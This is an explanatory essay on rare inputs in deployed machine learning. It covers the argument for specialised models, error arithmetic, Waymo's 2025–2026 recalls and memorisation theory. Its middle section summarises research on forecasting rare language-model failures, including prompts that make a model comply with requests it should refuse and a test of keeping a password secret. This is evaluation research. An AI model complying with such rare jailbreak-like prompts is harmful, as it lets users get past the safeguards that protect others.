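# Rare inputs in deployed machine learning and the case for specialised models

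## What the long tail is, and the argument for specialised models

In machine learning, the long tail is the many input categories that are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system receives. Deployed systems often handle common inputs well and fail on uncommon ones. One proposed remedy is to divide the inputs into groups and use a separate model for each. Casado and Bornstein (2020) argued for this approach in *Taming the Tail*, drawing on conversations with companies that build machine learning systems.

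In web search, for example, a few queries are very common every day, while a great many others appear only once. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that, according to John Mueller of Google, about 15% of each day's queries are ones Google has never seen before, and that this share has held steady since AI search arrived.

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts queries by topic. It collects past queries and pays people to label each one with the right topic. It holds some of these examples back as a test set and trains the model on the rest, which are the training data. Learning from examples labelled with the right answer is called supervised learning. The error rate is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong. An aggregate metric, such as overall accuracy, is a score averaged over the whole test set, so it can hide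 failures on rare inputs. If 20 of 1,000 test queries are medical questions in Welsh, and the model gets only those 20 wrong, its accuracy is still 98%.

The head consists of the few categories that each occur often. A slice is a subset of inputs with a shared property, such as medical questions in Welsh. A general model handles all inputs. A specialist is a model, or part of one, that handles a single slice. A system with several specialists needs a router, the component that assigns each input to a specialist.

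Researchers have not agreed on where the head ends and the tail begins. In image classification, they usually rank the classes by their number of training examples, from $n_1$ for the largest to $n_K$ for the smallest, and measure the skew by the imbalance ratio $\rho = n_1/n_K$. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) reports ratios from 10 to more than 1,000 in real datasets. It also follows the standard research definition, under which a small number of head classes hold the majority of the examples. Casado and Bornstein use nearly the opposite test, under which an input drawn at random should have at least a 50% chance of lying in the tail, so a dataset can easily pass one test and fail the other. For language models, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also found no single agreed definition in the work they reviewed in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language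 Models*.

### Three kinds of rarity

The simplest kind of rare input is one from a rare class. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of photo collections, which contain far more dogs than pandas. A classifier therefore has to learn to recognise pandas from fewer pictures.

A rare subgroup sits inside a common class. If most of the doves in the training data are white, a model will be less confident about a brown one, however many doves it has seen. Collecting equal numbers of every class does not cure this. When Tang and colleagues balanced the classes in a collection of everyday photographs, the attributes within each class were still long-tailed. They separate the two problems with Bayes' theorem. Let $z_c$ stand for the features that define a class (feathers, say) and $z_a$ for attributes that vary within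 it (colour, lighting, background). The probability that an input belongs to class $k$ is then

$$p(Y=k\mid z_c,z_a)=\frac{p(z_c\mid Y=k)}{p(z_c)}\cdot\frac{p(z_a\mid Y=k,z_c)}{p(z_a\mid z_c)}\cdot p(Y=k)$$

The last factor is the frequency of the class, which is low for pandas. The middle factor compares how common an attribute is within the class with how common it is among all inputs that share the class-defining features, and it is low for brown doves. Most earlier methods for long-tailed data corrected only the last factor. The middle factor also explains some misclassifications. For example, a model may mistake a harvester in a field for a tractor because tractors so often appear in fields.

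The remaining kind is a rare combination of features that are each common. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied it in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They took the words in the captions of CLIP's training images, dropped filler words and any word with 10,000 occurrences or fewer, and scored each pair of the remaining 21,718 words by its pointwise mutual information:

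$$\mathrm{pmi}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The score is high when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The formula divides by each word's own frequency, so a rare word does not by itself give a pair a low score. Qu and Xie then generated images for 200,000 pairs and asked CLIP to name one object in each. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the least typical pairings than on the 5% with the most typical. The gap was only slightly smaller in the largest version of CLIP (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8). Generated images might have oddities of their own, but the effect also appeared in real photographs, where pasting in a small picture of an unlikely companion object lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

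Rare combinations are hard to cover with specialised models because there are so many of them. Those 21,718 words alone form about 236 million pairs. A team can list its rare classes and, with some effort, its important subgroups, but it cannot build a model for every pair.

Real datasets mix these kinds of rarity. Waterbirds, a dataset used to test for such failures, shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3,498 of its 4,795 training images are in the largest group and 56, or 1.2%, are in the smallest, water birds on land. Neither water birds nor land backgrounds are scarce on their own. In another dataset that Yang and colleagues compared, the smallest group has no training images.

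A rare class can still be easy to recognise if it looks distinctive, as a panda does. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which some tail classes had higher accuracy than the head class. A team that counts examples without measuring errors may therefore build specialised models for slices that don't need them.

### The argument of 2020

Casado and Bornstein start from the size of the tail, which they say often makes up the majority of all inputs. As an illustration, they write that search terms with fewer than 100 searches a month account for 70% of all terms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts distinct terms rather than searches. If 300 terms drew 1,000 searches a month each and 700 terms drew 10 each, the tail would hold 70% of the terms but only about 2% of the traffic. In a companion essay from February of the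 same year, *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), they give a more relevant estimate, that the long tail holds as much as 40–50% of the intended functionality of the AI products they had examined.

Better figures now exist for at least one product, the AI assistant Claude. Its maker, Anthropic (2026), sorted a sample of February 2026 usage by task. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations in the consumer app, down from 24% three months earlier, and 33% of traffic through the developer interface. Not all of the remainder is tail, since the eleventh task may be common too. Still, most usage falls outside the top ten tasks, so Claude's developers could not get far by perfecting only those.

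The next claim is that supervised models do well where examples are plentiful and badly where they are sparse. Developers collect examples of the latest failure and retrain, and then users find another. Language models learn differently but show a similar weakness. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant signs.

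Casado and Bornstein argue that more data is not an adequate answer because its returns diminish. The cost of each additional data point falls as a company grows, but the benefit falls much faster, until developers "may need 10x more data to achieve a 2x subjective improvement". They also put development costs and failure rates at up to three to five times those of ordinary software. The result is a diseconomy of scale in which, according to their earlier essay, each new edge case costs more to fix and matters to fewer customers. *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* (Casado and Wang, 2023) later illustrated the same idea with hypothetical prices for a cherry-picking robot, which might cost $20 million to build at 80% accuracy, $200 million at 90% and $1 billion at 95%. On those numbers, going from 90% to 95% costs four times as much as reaching 90%.

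Casado and Bornstein's solution, which they call "componentizing", is to divide the task into bounded parts that are easy to reason about and train a separate model for each. Each part should be a global slice, meaning one that looks the same across customers. A model for one type of fraud, for example, can learn from every customer's data and serve them all, so the team doesn't have to build a new one for each customer. Choosing such parts takes knowledge of the subject, and they conclude that there is no substitute for "deep domain expertise". They report uses of the approach in advertising fraud detection, loan underwriting and content moderation, and give the most detail on bot detection at the internet company Cloudflare.

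The argument's weak point is the step from falling returns to dividing the problem among specialised models. Splitting a dataset creates no new examples, and a specialist trained only on its own slice has less data to learn from than a general model would. It can do better only if its part of the problem is so much simpler than the whole that fewer examples are enough. That is plausible for some tasks, but Casado and Bornstein rely on the word of engineers for whom dividing the problem worked, and give no accuracy figures comparing a divided system with an equally well-funded general model.

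### Three cases and their remedies

Casado and Bornstein sort problems into three cases and recommend componentizing in only one of them, after simpler measures have failed.

Bounded problems have almost no long tail. If linear or polynomial constraints describe the problem reasonably well, the advice is to avoid machine learning, especially deep learning. Complex models are expensive to maintain, and on small datasets they can do worse than simple ones. Where some learning is necessary, an engineer at the retail software company Shopify recommended logistic regression and random forests, two older methods that are cheap to run and fairly easy to interpret.

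In a global long tail, rare inputs are plentiful but similar across customers or regions, as in fraud detection and autonomous driving. A single general model, or an ensemble (several models whose outputs the system combines), can probably serve most users. The team can add data and adjust the model, though this tends to stop helping once it reaches the tail. It can also restrict what users can enter. LinkedIn supposedly had 17,000 entries relating to IBM until it introduced auto-complete. As a fallback when no model is good enough, the system can pass exceptional cases to a person, as some self-driving car companies do with remote operators. Componentizing is for problems where none of these approaches is feasible.

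A local long tail differs from customer to customer or place to place. One music streaming company needed a separate playlist model for every country it operated in, and vendors of factory analytics often end up with one for each customer or assembly line. Casado and Bornstein see no simple fix, but they mostly suggest consolidating models. A team can train one "meta model" across many customers, or adapt a large pretrained model to each customer with a little data. It can also join related models through a shared trunk, a set of network layers they all use, with thin task-specific branches on top. A marketing startup merged thousands of customer-specific models into one that was much cheaper to retrain, and another team merged seven product-specific shopping models into a single architecture that was reportedly twice as accurate. Although the essay recommends specialised models, one of its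 best-known results therefore comes from merging them. Casado and Bornstein also remark that a shared trunk, taken to its limit, looks a lot like a global model.

All of this evidence is informal. VentureBeat, which ran a modified version of the essay, lists both authors as partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they had money in the kind of company they were advising. They say their material comes from formal and informal conversations with dozens of machine learning teams, and they present it mostly in those teams' words. The multiple for development costs is explicitly anecdotal. The tenfold-data figure is based on a "subjective" improvement, with no task or metric given, so nobody could check it. These figures reflect what experienced engineers believed in 2020 and can't be used to calculate whether a particular specialised model would pay for itself.

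Casado's emphasis has since shifted. Casado and Wang argued that generative models avoid much of the old problem, partly because many of their uses have no single correct answer and users can correct the output as they go. Casado (2025), in *Bitter Economics*, wrote that on the winning path "compute overrides cleverness". Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, hold that frontier AI has vindicated the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that simple algorithms with a lot of computing power beat clever ones built on domain-specific human knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 advice about domain expertise. The later essays don't quite retract that advice, since they are about how AI companies grow and raise money, and Casado still considers AI a very inefficient way to solve many problems. The 2020 essay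 was mainly about supervised learning, and its authors observed that few companies were then using large pretrained models heavily in production.

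## Why rare inputs account for so many failures

Rare inputs cause most of a system's failures only if the model does far worse on them than on common inputs. The rarer they are, the greater this difference has to be.

### How errors divide between common and rare inputs

Suppose category $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of all inputs, and the model gets a share $e_i$ of that category wrong. The overall error rate is then

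$$E=\sum_i f_i\,e_i$$

and category $i$ causes a share $f_i e_i/E$ of all failures.

Suppose 5% of a system's inputs are rare, and it fails on 20% of those but only 0.5% of the common ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it fails on 1,000 rare ones and 475 common ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.5%, and rare inputs account for about 68% of its failures.

If the developers halve the error rate on common inputs, failures there drop to about 238, and the rare inputs' share of the total rises to about 81%, although the model handles them no worse than before. A similar shift probably happens as a product matures, because developers tend to fix common failures first. Users report those failures most often, and there is plenty of data for fixing them. In this example, halving the original error rate on rare inputs would remove 500 of the original 1,475 failures, more than the 475 removed by eliminating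 every error on common inputs.

The gap in error rates has to be large for any of this to hold. With two groups, rare inputs cause most failures only when

$$\frac{e_{\text{rare}}}{e_{\text{common}}}>\frac{f_{\text{common}}}{f_{\text{rare}}}$$

If rare inputs make up 5% of the total, they cause most failures only when their error rate is more than 19 times that of common inputs. In the example it is 40 times as high. If common inputs failed 2% of the time instead, they would produce 1,900 failures, and the rare inputs' share would fall to 34%. Once common inputs fail more than about 5.3% of the time, rare inputs can't cause most of the failures even if the model gets every one of them wrong. So rare inputs often don't cause most of the failures in a weak or early system, which still makes many mistakes on common inputs.

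Whether rare inputs cause most failures also depends on where someone draws the line between head and tail. If the tail is 1% of inputs, its error rate must be more than 99 times the head's for it to cause most failures. Under Casado and Bornstein's definition, the tail contains at least half of all inputs, so it causes most failures whenever its error rate is higher than the head's. It usually is higher, partly because a model may have to memorise individual rare examples to get them right, as the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued.

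Even when rare inputs as a whole cause most failures, a single category of them may cause very few. If the rare 5% consists of 100 equally common categories with the same error rate, each one causes 10 of the 1,475 failures. A perfect specialist for one category would remove 0.7% of the total, and the team would need about 74 perfect specialists to halve it. Specialised models therefore look more promising when a few rare categories cause many of the failures than when hundreds of categories each cause a few.

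Counting failures also gives them all equal weight. A team can correct for this by multiplying each term of the sum by the harm a failure in that category does. If a rare failure in the example did ten times as much harm as a common one, rare inputs would account for about 95% of the harm.

### How rare conditions add up within one case

So far each input has belonged to one category. A loan application or a car journey has many parts, and any of them can be unusual. If there are $m$ possible unusual conditions, each present in a share $p$ of cases and independent of the others, the share of cases with at least one of them is

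$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If 40 conditions each occur independently in 3% of cases, the probability that a case has at least one of them is $1-0.97^{40}$, or about 70%. About a third of cases have two or more.

A mortgage startup had this problem when it tried to automate loan approval. Its engineers correctly expected to be able to automate at least 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often each was needed. But most loans had something unusual about them, even though no single oddity was common. Some borrowers had federal subsidies that required extra paperwork, or income from alimony or a side job. Sometimes a roof repair was still in progress, or an ex-spouse was on the title. Once a person had to review a loan, the company could not give a meaningful instant answer, and automation lost most of its value.

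With the numbers above, a team can automate 90% of the conditions and still need people for most loans. Suppose every loan has 11 routine conditions, which software handles, plus whichever of the 40 unusual ones apply. The average loan then has 12.2 conditions, and software handles 90% of them, but a person still has to deal with the 70% of loans that have at least one unusual condition.

In a product like this, each repair is worth more than the one before. Automating the first of the 40 unusual conditions lowers the share of loans that need a person by 0.9 percentage points, while automating the last lowers it by 3 points. The team has to automate 18 of the 40 before half of the loans can go through without a person. The diseconomy of scale that Casado and Bornstein describe therefore applies only in part, because costs may well rise with each repair, but so does the benefit. A company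 that stops halfway will have paid for many repairs that did little for its customers.

The 70% figure depends on the conditions being independent, but real ones tend to cluster, which lowers the share of loans affected. A borrower with a side business, for example, is probably more likely than others to have irregular paperwork. If all 40 conditions always occurred together, only 3% of loans would have any. The startup's story is one engineer's recollection and includes no count of loans, so it gives only a loose idea of how large this effect is in practice.

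Partial automation can still be useful if a person can handle only the unusual part of a case. That doesn't work when the person has no time to respond, or has to understand the whole case first. Both problems came up in mortgages, because customers wanted an immediate answer and one requirement often depended on several others. In a self-driving car, help has to arrive in time to prevent a crash. The same engineer guessed that a self-driving car that needed a driver's help on one trip in 100 would have less than 10% of the value of a fully self-driving one, because someone would still have to sit at the wheel on every trip. When the work can wait and each item can be handled separately, as with support emails, automating 90% of it might save close to 90% of the labour.

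### Why small tests miss rare failures

Developers can repair only the failures they know about, and an ordinary test set reveals few of the rare ones. If a failure occurs on a share $p$ of inputs, a test of $n$ random inputs misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A test of 1,000 inputs therefore has a 90% chance of missing a failure that affects one input in 10,000. Developers need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, and at least as many again to confirm that a repair has worked. A service that receives a million inputs a day will fail this way about 100 times on its first day.

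Finding out which slices are weak is harder still. In the system described earlier, the tail makes up 5% of inputs, so a random test of 1,000 inputs would contain about 50 rare ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate on the whole tail, which might come out anywhere from 10% to 30%. But if the tail consists of 100 equally common categories, about 61 of them will have no test inputs.

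The gap between testing and deployment is much larger for widely used language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that appears once in a hundred million and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

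### Forecasting failures that a test did not contain

Even a larger test would cover fewer inputs than a deployment that receives billions. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the worst failures in deployment from a small test in which no failure had occurred.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on a language model's output varying from one run to the next. Running the same query many times shows how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour, a likelihood they call the query's elicitation probability. Many queries that look harmless in a single run have a small probability, below 1%, of producing the behaviour.

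The next step is to see how quickly the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which keeps the queries in the same order but spreads out the very small probabilities. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

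$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The worst query among $n$ should have a score that about one query in $n$ exceeds, so setting $S=1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour 1.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 3.6% of the time. Their scores are about −1.5 and −1.2, so a tenfold increase in queries adds 0.3. Two more tenfold increases add another 0.6, which gives a forecast score of −0.6 for the worst query in 100,000, or a probability of 16%.

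To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for information that a model should refuse to give. They used a small part of each set as the test and a much larger part to stand in for deployment. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of conditions, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts of the single worst query were within a factor of ten. The average error across those conditions was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

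A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the highest few, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a developer might accept a worst-case probability of 1% but reject one of 10%, and the forecast is often too imprecise to separate the two. It is still more informative than a test that found no failures. The more serious limitation is that test and deployment queries have to come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition because a language model wrote all the queries on a given topic in response to a single prompt, but queries from real users are more varied.

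The forecast can be wrong even when both sets come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deployment may include a kind of input too rare to appear in the test, and the line then describes only the other kinds. They checked this on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

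They divide the forecast's error into several parts. Sampling noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and usually pushes the forecast too high. Curvature can push the forecast too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or too high if they level off. A rare kind of input that the test lacks pushes the forecast too low. The last two effects depend on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum proposed training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast.

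The training method repeatedly divides a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. It fits the forecast line to the small set, measures how far the line misses the highest scores in the larger set, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap. A model could close the gap by becoming riskier on some inputs, so each score affects training only when the change would lower that score. If ordinary safety training lowers every score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same and the forecast may be as wrong as before.

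In one experiment, a language model had instructions never to reveal a password. Training for forecastability cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, while training only to minimise risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In another experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained traps. Forecastability training cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward. When Schwarzer and Niekum added a calibration step to both methods, the factors were 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training. The gain was smaller on the toxic WildChat prompts, where a gentler version of the training, which changes the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 for a small model.

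This approach depends on the large training set containing the rare inputs, so it probably does little for a kind of input that nobody has collected. Developers have to go and find examples of that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly argue that no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed if how a model handles them reveals little about how it will handle rare ones.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

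Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to describe several of its rare failures in public recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns its whole fleet and carries out these recalls by updating the software or limiting where and when the cars may drive, without sending them back to a workshop.

The company filed five such recalls in under a year. It gave the details of the first three in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports 25E084* (2025), *26E026* (2026) and *26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes its figures for the two filed in November 2026 from the recall documents.

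| Situation | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on operation from 20 April 2026; final remedy still in development at filing |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now; final remedy still in development |
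| Hand-directed traffic | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, complete by 6 November 2026 |

The vehicle figures count the cars running the affected software, so they don't measure how often it failed. The flood recall, for example, covered 3,791 cars and followed a single event.

The school-bus failure is the best documented. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then drove on too early. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and these had not caused the problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the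 path.

The failure came from an interaction between two parts of Waymo's software, after a change that was not specific to school buses, so Waymo didn't need to teach its cars what a school bus looks like. Because the situation makes up a small share of driving, an average over all traffic might have shown no harm from the new release, or even an improvement.

Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The update stops the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

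Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's update had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every affected car had the update. The update didn't necessarily make things worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, and the later incidents may come from a longer period and a larger fleet. They may also have other causes, which NHTSA intends to determine. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

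The flood recall followed an event on 20 April 2026, which The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places in San Antonio. An empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. This is a form of fallback, in which the cars avoid these conditions until the developers have a better solution and the company gives up some rides in the meantime.

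Freeway construction zones have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. It restricted freeway driving again and began restoring it on 25 June, with software meant to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available.

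Cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. According to Rivers, the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off by cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

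In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did so because cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which police weave across the lanes to hold traffic back, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

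The last recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. It is unusual for a person to direct traffic, and even more unusual for that person to then disappear from view. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, lists other variations, such as a person who isn't an officer or who directs the car onto a road it isn't allowed to use. As with the word pairs that Qu and Xie studied, there are far too many such combinations to build a model for each.

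These cases only partly support the idea of specialised models. Better recognition would have helped with the ramp closure signs in Phoenix, but with the flooded road and the school buses, the software responded wrongly to something it had already detected. The car had detected the water, and the cars had slowed or stopped for the buses. A specialised model could in principle handle the response too, but dividing a system into more components creates more places where two of them can conflict, as the prediction method and the priority-vehicle features did. The first three filings describe changes to recognition, priorities, speed and operating limits. None of them mentions a separate model for the slice involved, although they give too little detail about the software to rule one out.

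Waymo's overall record looks much better. Rivers cites Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Hogan considers the cars very adept in normal conditions. This is compatible with the recalls because a crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving, which makes up most of the miles. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't raise it. However, Claims Journal reports that two federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

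Recalls are also not a random sample of Waymo's failures. Some failures came to light because they were easy to see and alarming to watch. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the first school-bus investigation lists "Media Reports" as the prompt, and WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* traces the case to a video on an Atlanta television station. Other failures, such as braking needlessly or stopping in a poor place, may be far more common and rarely lead to a recall. Waymo's fleet also grew from about 2,000 cars in September 2025 to more than twice as many by November 2026, so rare failures would have come up about twice as often even if the failure rate per mile had not changed. To work out what share of Waymo's failures rare inputs cause, an outsider would need to know how often each situation arises and how often the cars mishandle it,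 and the recall filings give neither number.

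## Why a single model learns rare inputs poorly

A model may fail on a rare input because its training data contain few or no similar examples, or because training makes poor use of the examples they do contain. Dividing a system into specialised models can help only with the second problem.

### Categories missing from the training data

Training data can miss a rare category just as a small test can miss a rare failure. If a category makes up a share $p$ of inputs, it takes about $3/p$ random samples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains this result, known as the rule of three. A one-in-a-million category therefore needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and nearly 16 million for a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times.

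Nobody can list the categories that a dataset lacks, but it is possible to estimate how many future inputs will come from them. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Let $\Phi_1$ be the number of categories that appear exactly once in a sample of $n$. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future inputs from unseen categories is then

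$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

*Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives an example in which elements that appear only once make up a tenth of the sample, so about a tenth of future inputs will be of kinds the sample lacks.

This works because a sample removed at random and treated as the next input is new to the remaining $n-1$ samples only if it was the sole member of its category. The share of such singletons therefore estimates the chance that a new input is unfamiliar. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a bound of $2/(n+1)$ on the estimate's bias, which is negligible for large datasets. The true share of unfamiliar inputs also varies little from one random dataset to another. By an inequality in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), with 50,000 samples this share has less than a 1% chance of exceeding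 its average by more than one percentage point.

The estimate assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and that someone can sort the sample into categories. It therefore misses unlabelled subgroups, such as those that cause hidden stratification in medical images. It also gives only a total, so a team learns how much is missing but not which inputs to collect.

### Why a model has to memorise single examples

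Many categories appear only once in the training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) calculates how much accuracy a model loses when it fails to learn from those single examples.

In Feldman's model, inputs come from $N$ subpopulations, such as close-up photographs of one species of bird, and everything in a subpopulation has the same label. The learner doesn't know how common any particular subpopulation is. It may also be unable to predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen at least one member, because the other subpopulations reveal too little about it. In that case it has to memorise the example. Feldman measures memorisation as

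$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training method, $S$ is the dataset, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same dataset without example $i$, and $h$ is a trained model. If models trained with a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10% of the time, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.85.

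The theorem relates a model's error to the singletons it gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{singletons that } A \text{ does not fit}]$$

The term $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any method could achieve, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, then

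$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

A model that gets a singleton wrong will probably get the rest of its subpopulation wrong too, so each such mistake adds the subpopulation's expected frequency to the error rate. This assumes that learning one member carries over to the others, which is plausible when they look alike.

Feldman's main example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training samples. The frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$ (Zipf's law). About 37,000 subpopulations don't appear in the training data, 8,500 appear once, and 4,200 appear more than once. Subpopulations that appear once account for about 17% of the samples, so by the Good–Turing estimate about 17% of future inputs come from unseen subpopulations. With ten equally common labels, a guess on these inputs is right a tenth of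 the time, so even the best method has an error rate of about 15%.

In this example $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Guessing the singletons' labels instead of fitting them therefore adds $0.17\times0.47\times0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, to a method's error rate, bringing it to 22%.

Many of the 8,500 singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever occur again, but the learner can't tell which ones. In another of Feldman's examples, half of all inputs come from subpopulations that each have a frequency of $1/n$, and half from much rarer ones that each have a frequency of $1/n^2$. With $n = 1{,}000$ training samples, about 184 singletons come from the first kind and 500 from the second. Memorising one of the 184 helps with one future input in 1,000, while memorising one of the 500 helps with one in a million. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart by their counts,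 because all 684 appeared exactly once. If it memorised none of them, it would avoid storing 500 nearly useless examples, but it would have to guess on the subpopulations behind the other 184, which supply about 18% of future inputs.

The same reasoning can justify memorising an example whose label might be wrong, provided that the given label is still the most likely one. If every rare subpopulation has a frequency far below $1/n$, failing to memorise the singletons adds almost no error, however many there are. Most of the added error comes from subpopulations rare enough to appear about once in the training data but common enough to come up again.

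Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and gave each image a memorisation score by comparing models trained with it to models trained without it. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The difference is small, but the memorised set also contained outliers and mislabelled images, which probably contributed little. Clearer support came from 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, for each of which exactly one memorised training image raised accuracy by at least 15 points. In most of these pairs, the images looked alike.

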